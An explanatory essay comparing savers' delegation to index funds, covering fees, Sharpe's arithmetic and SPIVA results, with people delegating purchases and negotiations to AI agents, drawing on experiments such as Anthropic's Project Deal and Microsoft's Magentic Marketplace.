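# What mass delegation to index funds teaches about delegating choices to AI

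## What savers hand to an index fund and what people hand to an AI agent

An index fund holds the shares on a published list in fixed proportions, without judging what any of them is worth. Tens of millions of people now save this way. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or firm, such as searching, buying, negotiating or investing, rather than only giving advice. Both are forms of delegation, in which another party makes the choices and the person who delegated them keeps the gains and losses. Economists have had decades to measure how indexing affected share prices, votes in companies and the number of firms that control those votes, while delegation to AI agents is only a few years old. The effects of indexing may hold some warning for AI agents if the same mechanisms operate in both, though some of them probably don't.

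### Shares, funds and indexes

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. Its holder gets part of any profit the company pays out, can sell the share, and can usually vote at company meetings, for instance on who sits on the board. A fund pools many savers' money and buys shares with it. In an active fund, paid managers choose shares they expect to do better than the market. An index is a list of companies with a rule for how much each one counts. Index providers write both, and the big ones are S&P Dow Jones, MSCI, FTSE Russell and Nasdaq. The best-known index, the S&P 500, covers about 500 large US companies. An index fund buys shares in every company on such a list, or in a representative sample of them (Investment Company Institute, *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*, 2026), without trying to work out which companies are underpriced.

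Most indexes weight companies by market value, which is the share price times the number of shares. In *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms*, Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani (2026) show how a fund copies such an index. If the fund has A to invest, one company's market value is M, and all the companies in the index are together worth T, the fund puts A × M/T into that company. Dividing by M gives the fraction of the company the fund owns, A/T, which is the same for every company in the index. A fund with $10 billion that tracks an index worth $50 trillion owns 0.02% of each company. (Providers usually leave out shares that founders and other long-term holders never sell, which complicates the calculation a little.) When a share price rises, the value of the fund's stake rises with it, so the fund doesn't need to trade. It trades when savers put money in or take it out, and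 when the provider changes the list of companies.

### How large indexing has become

Vanguard opened the first index fund for ordinary savers in 1976, but it sold badly. The Economist's *How to think about the unstoppable rise of index funds*, drawing on a history by the journalist Robin Wigglesworth, dates the real success of index funds to the 2000s. By then savers could also buy index ETFs (exchange-traded funds), which trade on a stock exchange like shares. According to the Investment Company Institute, the US fund industry's trade body, index funds held 19% of the money in long-term US funds in 2010, 40% in 2020 and 52% at the end of 2025. *Active Funds Trounced by Passive in the Past Year, Morningstar Finds*, in Barron's, reported that passive assets overtook active ones at the end of 2023.

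In June 2026, index funds held $21.88 trillion and active funds held $18.83 trillion, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). Index funds therefore held 53.7% of the total, and 63.8% among funds that hold US shares. That month, investors put a net $65 billion into index funds of US shares and took $24 billion out of the active ones.

People often quote those shares of fund money as if they were shares of the stock market. Index funds of US shares held 19% of the US market at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015, according to the Investment Company Institute. Over the same period, the portion held by active funds fell from 18% to 11%, and the portion held by all other investors, such as households, pension funds and hedge funds, fell from 71% to 69%. So the fund statistics mostly reflect a move away from paying someone to choose shares,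 with little change among investors outside funds.

Some of those outside investors, however, index without using an index fund. A pension fund can copy the S&P 500 in-house, and a "closet indexer" sells itself as active but holds something very close to the index. Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is*, found a way to count them using the jump in trading volume on the day a company joins an index, when everyone who tracks that index has to buy the company's shares. As Loualiche (2023) explains in a conference discussion of their work with the same title, the money tracking the index times the company's weight in it equals the volume traded times the price. Volume, price and weight are observable, so one can solve for the money. If a newcomer has a weight of 0.1% and an extra $200 million of its shares change hands that day (invented figures),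 about $200 billion must be tracking the index.

By this method, Chinco and Sammon put passive ownership at 33.5% of the US market in 2021, when index funds held 16%. An earlier draft put it at 37.8%, the figure reported in Advisor Perspectives' *Passive Stock Investors Are Bigger Market Force Than Thought, Study Says* (2022), so the estimate is approximate. Huebner (2024), in *The Rise of Passive Investing*, uses a broader test based on how closely an institution's portfolio matches market values, and finds that active investors fell from 81% to 59% between 2001 and 2020. The passive share of the US market is therefore between a fifth and two fifths, depending on who counts as passive, and it has risen by every measure.

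Becker and colleagues have since extended the count to the rest of the world. They classify a fund by whether it trades little, holds many companies, owns a similar fraction of each, and changes its positions in proportion. They also check whether its name or description mentions an index. Weighted by money, their classifications match those of the research firm Morningstar 98.4% of the time. Index-based investors held 3.0% of world market value in early 2004 and 16.9% at the end of 2023. Over the same period, the number of companies in which they owned a tenth or more rose from 232 to about 5,300. In the United States, the most heavily indexed companies are mid-sized, which matters for the research designs described later.

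BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the Big Three, manage the most index money, partly because tracking an index costs little more for a trillion dollars than for a billion. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *The Specter of the Giant Three*, calculated that their combined stake in the average S&P 500 company rose from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* put it at around 20% in 2025. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) gives a lower figure, 15–16% of the S&P 500 as a whole. The gap may arise because an average across companies counts them all equally, while a share of the whole index gives larger companies more weight. Index funds own a smaller share of the ten largest US companies than of other large ones, according to the fund manager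 Dimensional's *Have Index Funds Built the Giants?*, which would lower the whole-index figure.

### Four things in one purchase

A saver who buys an index fund gives up choosing shares, researching them, voting them, and setting the rule the fund follows. Most buyers probably think only about the first.

Research is the exception among the tasks savers hand over, because nobody takes it on. An active manager studies companies and charges for it. An index fund doesn't pay for this research but buys at prices that other investors' research has helped set, so critics accuse it of free-riding.

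Savers also hand over their shareholder votes, which funds normally leave to their managers, according to the Investment Company Institute. Funds cast nearly 10.3 million votes in the year to June 2025, and the average investment company voted on more than 1,600 proposals. The Big Three's share of the vote exceeds their stake because many other shareholders don't vote. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance cites a finding that roughly 71% of retail shareholders do not. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that the Big Three cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies. A 20.5% stake produces that share if holders of about 18% of the shares don't vote.

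A manager that leaves the choice of shares to an index can still be active in how it votes them. US law uses "passive" in a separate sense, under which an investor with more than 5% of a company may use a short disclosure form only if it does not intend to influence who controls the company. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, brought no charges against the Big Three over a 2021 shareholder revolt at ExxonMobil, but warned that coordinated pressure campaigns could make them ineligible for the short form.

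The rule belongs to the index provider, a company most savers have never dealt with. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Indexed Asset Survey 2025* counts about $19.8 trillion indexed to the company's lists, including about $5.2 trillion in exchange-traded derivatives. The rule also leaves room for judgement, since a committee picks the members of the S&P 500.

Someone who switches from an active fund to an index fund was already letting a fund manager choose stocks and vote the shares on their behalf. After the switch, nobody researches stocks for them, and the fund's holdings follow a rule written by someone outside the fund.

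### What an AI agent takes over

A person hands a choice over to an AI agent only when the agent acts for them, not when it just gives advice. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on how AI agents could affect markets, distinguish agents that carry out an entire task, such as comparing prices or negotiating a contract, from agents that help a person decide. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, use "proxy consumer" for an AI system that recommends purchases, makes them, or does both.

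Suppose a person tells an agent to buy a used car. The agent picks which sellers to look at, reads the listings, bargains and pays. The buyer hands over both the choice and the research, as a saver does with an index fund, but unlike the fund, the agent does research, and it may do more than the buyer would have done. The shareholder vote has no obvious counterpart in buying a car. Investing through an agent can involve voting, though, and here the two kinds of delegation already overlap. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive* (2026) notes that J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo have adopted AI-enabled tools for proxy voting, the casting of shareholders' votes without attending the meeting.

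Index funds and AI agents differ most in the rule they follow. An index is public and identical for everyone, so anybody can check whether a fund matched it. An agent's working goal comes partly from the user's request, partly from the developer's training and partly from instructions that the user generally can't see. Hadfield and Koh conclude that even though such agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Shahidi and colleagues add that users often can't state their preferences in full, and that an agent can misread what they do state. In their example, a house seller wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer is much harder to act for because schools, commute, layout, neighbours and a dozen other things matter. Savers in an index fund are more like the seller, and because they all want roughly the same simple thing, one rule can serve millions of them.

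The number of people who let AI agents act for them is much harder to measure than the amount of money in index funds. A dollar is either in an index fund or not, and a trade body adds up the dollars every month. But the same person can ask an AI system to compare insurers, which is advice, and then let it renew the policy, which is delegation. Surveys about "using AI" count both, so their figures are at best an upper limit on delegation. Shahidi and colleagues predict that agents will catch on first in markets where people already hire human agents or rely on big matching platforms, such as job search and real estate. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, only in January 2025, according to Hadfield and Koh. Any claim that delegation to agents has already reached the scale of indexing would be a guess.

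### How far indexing was an experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event gives a treatment to some people or companies and not to others, roughly as a coin toss would. The rise of indexing as a whole was not a natural experiment, because savers, their employers or their advisers chose the funds.

Much else changed as indexing grew, so a chart showing that something got worse over the same years is weak evidence that indexing caused it. Average fees on US equity mutual funds fell 62% between 1996 and 2025, and active funds got cheaper along with index funds, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees Remained Near Historic Lows in 2025* (2026). Financial advisers moved from commissions to fee-based accounts, which Morningstar says boosted the move to index funds. A 2019 regulation made it easier to launch ETFs, and Morningstar records a surge of launches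 after it took effect.

Researchers have therefore looked for places where something close to chance decides how much of a company index funds own, such as the line between two indexes. FTSE Russell ranks US companies by market value and puts roughly the largest 1,000 in the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 in the Russell 2000. Companies ranked 990 and 1,010 are nearly alike, and a little noise in share prices can swap their places. But trackers own the fraction A/T of each company, and that fraction has tended to be larger for the Russell 2000, whose members together are worth far less. A company that lands just below the line thus gets more index ownership for reasons that have little to do with the company. Huebner shows that trading in shares of the cooler maker YETI spiked as passive funds adjusted to its move up to the Russell 1000 on 25 June 2021. This method has become somewhat weaker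 since 2007, when the provider began leaving companies in their old index unless they move well past the line.

The other source is additions to an index. When a company joins the S&P 500, funds that track the index must buy its shares, whatever anyone thinks of the company, so researchers can study the effects of forced buying. The additions aren't truly random, because a committee chooses them and the chosen companies have often been doing well. Greenwood and Sammon (2024), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that the average abnormal return from joining the index (the gain beyond what the wider market explains) fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% over the past decade, even though far more money now tracks the index.

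Both designs compare companies with somewhat more index ownership to companies with somewhat less, in a market where indexing is already common. Neither can show directly what happens when a whole market shifts at once, which is what we would most like to know about AI agents. Studies of AI agents have one advantage here, because a software company can switch an agent on for a random half of its users.

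Papers on index funds and papers on AI agents rarely cite each other, so most of the links between the columns below are inferences that nobody has tested.

| Mechanism | Index funds | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the person who delegates | Lower fees and a return close to the market's | Better decisions, or similar ones for less effort |
| Free-riding on research | Fewer investors pay for the research that informs prices | Fewer people work out answers that others could reuse |
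| Control that comes with the purchase | Managers vote savers' shares | Agents settle whatever the user left unsaid |
| Taking the choice back | Pass-through voting, which lets savers direct the votes on their part of the shares | Approval steps and standing instructions |
| Concentration | The Big Three and a few index providers | A few developers of the underlying models |
| One agent for rivals | Common ownership: the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies | Competitors rely on the same AI system |
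| Private gain with shared loss of control | Each saver gains while voting power gathers in few hands | Each user gains while decisions drift out of human hands |

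## Why savers who stopped choosing shares came out ahead

A saver doesn't need skill or luck to gain by moving from an active fund to an index fund. Most of the gain comes from lower costs, and simple arithmetic explains why paying more for an active fund doesn't, on average, bring a better return. The Nobel prize-winning economist William Sharpe set out this arithmetic in three pages.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

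Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, begins by choosing a market, such as the shares in the S&P 500, and sorting everyone who owns part of it into two groups. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value. Everyone else is active, including households and hedge funds. Suppose passive investors own a fraction p of the market and earn a return of r_p, while active investors earn r_a. The two groups together own the whole market, so its return is the weighted average of theirs:

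market return = p × r_p + (1 − p) × r_a

Passive investors own a small copy of the market, so before costs they earn the market return. The market return is the average of passive and active returns, weighted by the money invested each way, so active investors must also earn the market return on average before costs. But they pay for more research and trading, so after costs the average active dollar earns less than the average passive dollar by the difference in costs.

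Sharpe's proof doesn't require share prices to be right, and it allows for talented managers. But whatever a talented manager gains over the market, other active investors lose. Sharpe adds that the managers who beat the market after costs must manage a minority of the active money. This is slightly too strong, because nine-tenths of that money could beat the market by a little if the other tenth lost enough. The proof establishes only how active money does on average, so the number of funds that fall short has to be counted.

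Small differences in fees add up over a working life. Suppose a saver leaves $10,000 in a fund for 40 years, and the shares return 7% a year before fees. With a yearly fee of 0.05%, the money grows to $10,000 × 1.0695^40, or about $147,000. With a fee of 0.7%, it grows to $10,000 × 1.063^40, or about $115,000. The more expensive fund leaves the saver with 22% less because the manager takes the fee every year from the whole balance, including past gains.

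Those fees are close to what people pay. *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026), an Investment Company Institute paper, puts the asset-weighted average fee in 2025 at 0.64% for active equity mutual funds and 0.05% for index equity mutual funds. In 1996 the figures were 1.08% and 0.27%. Morningstar's *US Fund Fee Study* (2026), which covers a wider range of funds, reports 0.57% for active funds and 0.09% for broad index funds. Doing without stock pickers accounts for only part of the gap. Li points out that index funds are also larger (the average index equity mutual fund holds $15.0 billion, against $2.8 billion for an active one) and concentrate on big US companies, whose shares are cheaper to manage.

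Index funds can also be expensive. According to Li's figures, a tenth of index equity mutual funds charge 1.49% a year or more, and the unweighted average fee is 0.47%. Savers pay only 0.05% on the average dollar because they have put most of their money in the cheapest funds.

### Pedersen's correction

Sharpe's proof has a loose end, which he mentions in a footnote. It assumes that passive investors bought their shares before the period began and sell nothing until it ends. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, argues that this matters, since the market itself keeps changing. Companies list their shares for the first time, issue more of them or buy some back. Someone who bought every listed US share in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60% of the market ten years later. (Pedersen is a principal at AQR, an investment management firm,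 as well as a professor.)

Index investors have to trade to keep holding the market, and active investors can profit by taking the other side. When a company first sells shares to the public, informed investors ask for a lot of them if the price looks low and stay away if it looks high. An index fund that always asks for its proportional part therefore gets all the shares it requested in bad offerings but only some of them in good ones, and has to buy the rest after the price has jumped. Active investors can also profit when a company joins an index, by buying its shares beforehand and selling them to index funds at a higher price.

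New listings add about 1.2% to the market each year, and companies have sold them about 15% too cheaply, so Pedersen estimates that an index investor who misses the discount loses about 0.18% a year. The estimated loss from later share issues is about 0.06%. For index changes, Pedersen relies on an earlier study by Antti Petajisto, which put the cost at 0.21–0.28% a year for the S&P 500 and 0.38–0.77% for the Russell 2000. These estimates use different definitions of the market, so they can't be combined into one total. The S&P 500 figure is probably too high for today, because it assumes an average price jump of 8.8% for companies joining the index, and Greenwood and Sammon found that the jump has since almost vanished.

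In a rough calculation, if index investors hold a fraction p of the market and lose L per dollar in these trades, active investors share a gain of p × L across the remaining 1 − p. Active investors therefore come out ahead by L/(1 − p) before fees. With a third of the market passive and L at 0.28%, their lead is 0.42 percentage points. That is less than the 0.59-point difference in average fees in Li's data, so Sharpe's conclusion still holds after the correction. For the Russell 2000, a loss at the top of Petajisto's range would reverse that conclusion. The formula also implies that the rewards for active investors grow as they become scarcer. Pedersen likewise expects the passive share to keep rising but to stop somewhere short of 100%.

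Pedersen's practical advice is nearly the same as Sharpe's. Active managers can add value as a group, but their fees have mostly offset it, and Pedersen calls the low-cost index fund "one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance".

### How active funds have done

S&P Dow Jones Indices has published a scorecard called SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active) since 2002. The company earns money from indexes, so it has an interest in the result, but its method is simple enough to judge. Its *SPIVA By the Numbers* explains that the researchers list every active fund on sale at the start of a period and count how many survived and beat their index. Every other fund counts as a failure, including those that closed or merged. Leaving out the funds that disappeared would make active management look much better than it was. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that over 20 years, most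 of the failures among funds holding a broad mix of large US companies are funds that no longer exist.

*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), the latest edition of the scorecard, reports that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. The share was 79% in 2025, 89% over the five years to the end of 2025, and 86% over the ten years to the same date. A majority of these funds has beaten the index in only three of the scorecard's 25 years.

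One-year results are weak evidence of skill, though. InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026) reports that only 41% of small-company funds trailed their index in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 69% did. Managers of these funds often also hold some larger companies. Large companies did better in 2025 and small ones did better in early 2026, so this habit first helped the managers and then hurt them. Sharpe warned in 1991 about this kind of mismatch between a fund's holdings and its index.

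Counting funds can also mislead, since Sharpe's result concerns dollars. In 2025, 82.5% of the funds holding a broad mix of large companies trailed the S&P 500. Yet weighted by money they returned 19.7% on average, according to Ganti, while the index returned 17.9%. A few very large funds had done well, so the average active dollar in that category beat the index even as most funds lost to it. (This doesn't break Sharpe's rule, which covers all active investors and not one category of fund.)

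Over longer periods, the average dollar invested in active funds also trails the index. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports SPIVA figures for the 20 years to 2025, when 95% of active US stock funds trailed the broad US index. The average fund fell short by 2.59 percentage points a year, and the average dollar by 1.47. Sharpe's arithmetic is about the average dollar, so theFIGURE to compare with it is 1.47. That is well above the difference in fees, and the rest probably comes from trading costs, cash that funds kept out of the market, and holdings in smaller companies during years when the largest ones did better.

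*SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, adds the fees back for the ten years to 2025, which helps to separate these causes. Among stock funds, the share that trailed their index fell from 87% to 71%, so most would have trailed even if they had charged nothing. Among bond funds it fell from 73% to 38%, so most beat their index before fees, but more than half of those then charged more than they had gained. Pedersen's paper suggests that such gains can come from trading with some big players in bond markets who aren't trying to beat anyone, such as central banks steering the economy and pension funds matching their debts. Sharpe's definition counts those players as active investors, so active investors as a group still only match the market before fees.

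Twice a year, Morningstar makes a stricter comparison by measuring active funds against real index funds, which charge fees. Just over 40% of active funds across all categories survived and beat comparable index funds in the year to June 2026, according to Funds Society. Over ten years 75% fell behind, as InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* reports, and among funds of large, fast-growing US companies only 5% survived and beat comparable index funds. So the long-run result doesn't depend on comparing funds with an index that has no fees, or on which firm makes the comparison.

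A saver who could spot good managers in advance could ignore these averages, but past results don't seem to help much in spotting them. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that US stock funds in the top half of the rankings stayed there for five years less often than they would have by chance.

Large institutions may be an exception. Pedersen cites a 2016 study in which managers of institutional money beat their benchmarks by 0.42 percentage points a year after fees. But in the SPIVA scorecard, 87% of institutional accounts invested in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 after fees over ten years. These figures could both be right, because the first is an average return, the second is a share of accounts, and they cover different years. A pension fund can afford staff to search for good managers, which most savers can't. If institutions do beat the market,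 then by Sharpe's arithmetic other investors must trail it, and households that pick their own shares are the obvious candidates.

### Households that traded often

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and those that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $26,900 in the market and about $19,100 for the most frequent traders.

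Bad choices of shares explain surprisingly little of this. In a passage that Mengli Sha quotes, Barber and Odean report that frequent and infrequent traders earned much the same before costs. After costs, the infrequent traders earned 18.5%, slightly more than the market. These households chose their own shares and did fine on average because they rarely traded them. Some of what savers gain from an index fund may therefore come from trading less, whatever the fund holds. An index fund also spreads the risk over far more companies than most households own shares in.

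The penalty for frequent trading is probably smaller now. Trading was expensive in the early 1990s and has become much cheaper.

### What society saves and what only changes hands

An index fund spares its investors the fees that pay analysts to look for underpriced shares, and the losses from selling shares too cheaply to other investors. Only avoiding the fees is a saving for society as a whole, because it frees the analysts' time for other work, while the money lost on a bad trade goes to another investor.

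*Presidential Address* (French, 2008) estimates how much more investors as a group spend on investing than they would if nearly everyone held the market passively. It counts fund fees, institutions' management costs, hedge fund fees and trading costs, but leaves out extra taxes and losses to other investors because those are transfers. The extra cost averaged 0.67% of the value of the US stock market each year from 1980 to 2006. If that cost stayed fixed in dollars forever and investors discounted it at 6.7% a year, its present value would be a tenth of the market's value. The Tuck School of Business, where French teaches, reports that the extra cost reduced the average investor's cumulative return over the period by 92 percentage points.

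The estimate has weaknesses. French assumes that passive investors neither gain nor lose when they trade with others. Pedersen disputes this assumption, but it affects what an investor would gain by switching more than what society spends. The total also counts fees in full, even though part of each fee is the management company's profit, which is arguably another transfer, from savers to the company's owners.

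Society's total spending on trying to beat the market stayed between 0.61% and 0.74% of market value in 24 of the 27 years to 2006, even as institutions shifted much of their money to passive investing. Trading costs fell from 0.55% to 0.21%, but spending on mutual funds rose from 0.11% to 0.32%, and hedge funds added another 0.13%. Individual savers could therefore cut their own costs by indexing without any visible fall in the total, though most of the growth in index funds came after 2006.

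Not all of that spending is wasted. French argues that it also pays for price discovery, the process by which trading brings what people know about a company into its share price. Each active investor pays the full cost of their own research but gets only a small part of the benefit, so there is no reason to expect investors to do the right amount of research. French doesn't try to determine whether society spends too much or too little on it.

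### What made the delegation reliable

Low costs would have helped savers little if index funds had failed to do what they promised or lost the money. Several safeguards, some much older than indexing, made that unlikely.

First, an index fund commits in advance to a published rule. Sharpe insisted that a fair test of a manager needs a benchmark chosen beforehand, since a manager who can pick it afterwards will usually find a flattering one.

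A public rule also makes a fund's results quick to check. Mutual funds publish their value every trading day, and an index fund that charges 0.05% a year should trail its index by about that much. Active funds take far longer to judge. Suppose an active fund trails its index by an average of one percentage point a year, but luck moves its yearly result by about five points either way (invented figures). By the usual test of two standard errors, it would take (2 × 5/1)² = 100 years to distinguish the shortfall from luck. If an index fund trailed by half a point a year and luck moved its yearly result by a twentieth of a point, the same test would take about two weeks.

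But the check shows only whether the fund followed the rule, not whether the rule is a good one. The trading costs Pedersen describes are already part of the index's return, because the index adds companies at high prices and drops them at low ones. A fund can therefore match its index perfectly while its investors bear those costs.

Fund managers also don't hold the shares they manage. In the United States a separate custodian, usually a bank, holds them for the fund, so they still belong to the fund if the manager goes bankrupt. The law requires the manager, as a fiduciary, to put the interests of the fund's investors ahead of its own. The fund's board, which includes directors independent of the manager, has to approve the management contract, and investors can sue over excessive fees.

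Savers can also leave an index fund easily. A mutual fund buys back its shares at that day's value, and investors can sell an ETF at any time during the trading day. Some savers do face obstacles, such as tax on their gains or a workplace pension plan that offers few funds.

Managers also compete hard on fees, because funds that track the S&P 500 hold practically the same shares and differ in little else. According to Li, 78% of the money in index equity funds is in the cheapest quarter of them. Vanguard's unusual structure adds to the pressure on fees. Investors own its US funds, which own the management company, so surplus can go into lower fees instead of to outside shareholders. BlackRock and State Street do have outside shareholders, yet they charge similar fees for their S&P 500 funds, so competition can evidently achieve much of the reduction in fees without Vanguard's structure.

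Custodians, fiduciary duties and easy exit protect investors in active funds just as well as those in index funds, yet the active investors still did worse. These safeguards can explain why savers were willing to hand over their money, but they can't explain why index funds served them better. The difference must be that index funds follow a published rule and can be quickly checked against it, which let savers choose on price without having to judge anyone's skill. Few of the tasks people give to AI agents come with a rule that makes checking this easy.

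## Whether people who delegate to AI agents come out ahead

People use AI agents mainly for the results. Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons to delegate. An agent may choose better than its user would, because the user lacks information or can't work through all of it. Or it may choose about as well, or even slightly worse, but save enough effort to make delegating worthwhile.

The first reason applies most strongly where firms profit from customers' mistakes. Many people pick a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, which earns the phone company more. An agent that chose by past usage would end that. The second reason covers chores that people would otherwise skip. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once, or start negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027, because this uses computing power rather than its user's time. Suppose an agent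 saves its user two hours but books a hotel that costs $8 more than the best one available. If the user values an hour at $15, they come out $22 ahead, though an experiment that scores only the choice of hotel would record a loss.

Some of these gains may shrink as more people use agents. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between shops largely persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected it to end them.

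In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published reply to the chapter, Rothschild complains that researchers tend to compare agents with an all-knowing shopper instead of the people who would otherwise do the shopping. Those people often have only a vague idea of what they want, so an agent that gets it wrong isn't always at fault. Rothschild also thinks an agent that completes a purchase needs a stricter test than one that draws up a shortlist, because nobody checks the choice before the money is spent.

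### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the most recent of the experiments, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and had an agent trade with other people's agents. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, though it is much closer to guessing than to full agreement. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about their users.

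Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an earlier market, which the company ran in December 2025 with 69 employees. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded without checking back with them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

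Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, though only one version counted. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and Anthropic didn't reveal the difference until afterwards. In these mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When the same item sold in more than one version, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12.

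The participants hardly noticed the price differences. They rated deals by both models as almost exactly fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 favours neither side. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Anthropic sells stronger models and so has an interest in showing that they get better deals, and the participants, its own employees, aren't typical customers. But the models were assigned at random, so the price differences are hard to explain away.

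### A bargain in numbers

An index fund doesn't have to beat anyone for its investors to gain, but agents bargaining over a price are dividing a fixed amount between their users. Suppose two agents negotiate the sale of a bike for a seller who would accept any price above $40 and a buyer who would pay up to $80. If they agree on a price P, the seller gains P − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − P. The two gains always add up to $40, so each extra dollar one agent wins for its user is a dollar less for the other user.

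Suppose two equally good agents agree on a price of $60, while a stronger agent moves the price $10 in its user's favour and costs $3 more to use.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price | Seller's gain after fees | Buyer's gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| Strong | Basic | $70 | $27 | $10 |
| Basic | Strong | $50 | $10 | $27 |
| Strong | Strong | $60 | $17 | $17 |

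Each person ends up with more money by using the strong agent, getting $27 instead of $20 if the other person doesn't use it and $17 instead of $10 if the other person does. But if both pay for it, each ends up with $17, compared with $20 if neither had.

Sharpe's arithmetic has a similar structure, since active investors as a group pay to beat a market that they can't beat on average. But an index investor can earn the average return without competing, while a bike seller can't get the average price without striking a deal with someone. The nearest thing to an index fund in shopping is probably a posted price, which protects people who bargain badly because everyone pays the same. Agents could weaken that protection because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, a firm that learns customers' preferences from their agents can charge each customer a different price.

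Both sides can still gain if the deal wouldn't have happened without agents. A seller who would have left the bike in the garage is $10 better off with a basic agent that gets only $50 for it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of agents that buy supplies for firms, distinguishes creating value from transferring it to the other side and from destroying it. An agent can destroy value, for instance, by delaying a good deal or accepting one that is worse than no deal. Firms have many suppliers too small to be worth a person's time to negotiate with, and agents could create value there.

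In Project Deal, the price differences were transfers between buyers and sellers. The two extra deals per person are harder to classify. An Opus agent may have found a trade that nobody else would have made, or it may just have reached an item before a Haiku agent did.

Users also differ in how well they instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra find that people's gender and personality help predict how their agents fare, even though the agents have no access to this information. Presumably the differences come through in the instructions people give. Some of the patterns reverse those seen among people who bargain face to face. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue what one actually wants "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

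This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. In Project Swap, the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did, and in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. But the terms people gave their agents did matter. Sellers in Project Deal who wanted hard bargaining also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and their items sold for roughly $6 more, nearly all of it due to the higher asking prices. Preparation may matter too. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between negotiating agents in which the winner combined standard negotiation preparation with methods specific to AI.

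### Agents that shop

Most purchases involve little haggling, and an agent mainly has to find something suitable. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents for up to 100 customers could search among 300 businesses, message them, and pay. Each customer wanted certain dishes or services at a low price, plus extras such as outdoor seating. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing, so the customer lost whatever the agent had paid.

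When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but those running on the main commercial models still beat a shopper who doesn't check the extras and just picks the cheapest business with the right menu.

Part of the case for agents is that they can search without tiring, but most of the models in this experiment contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, so a business would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food. Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers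 are equally good. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain why longer lists left customers worse off, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied only how agents choose a product. They showed agents a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows and asked them to buy one for a typical person. Between trials they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to see which of these affected the agents' choices. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

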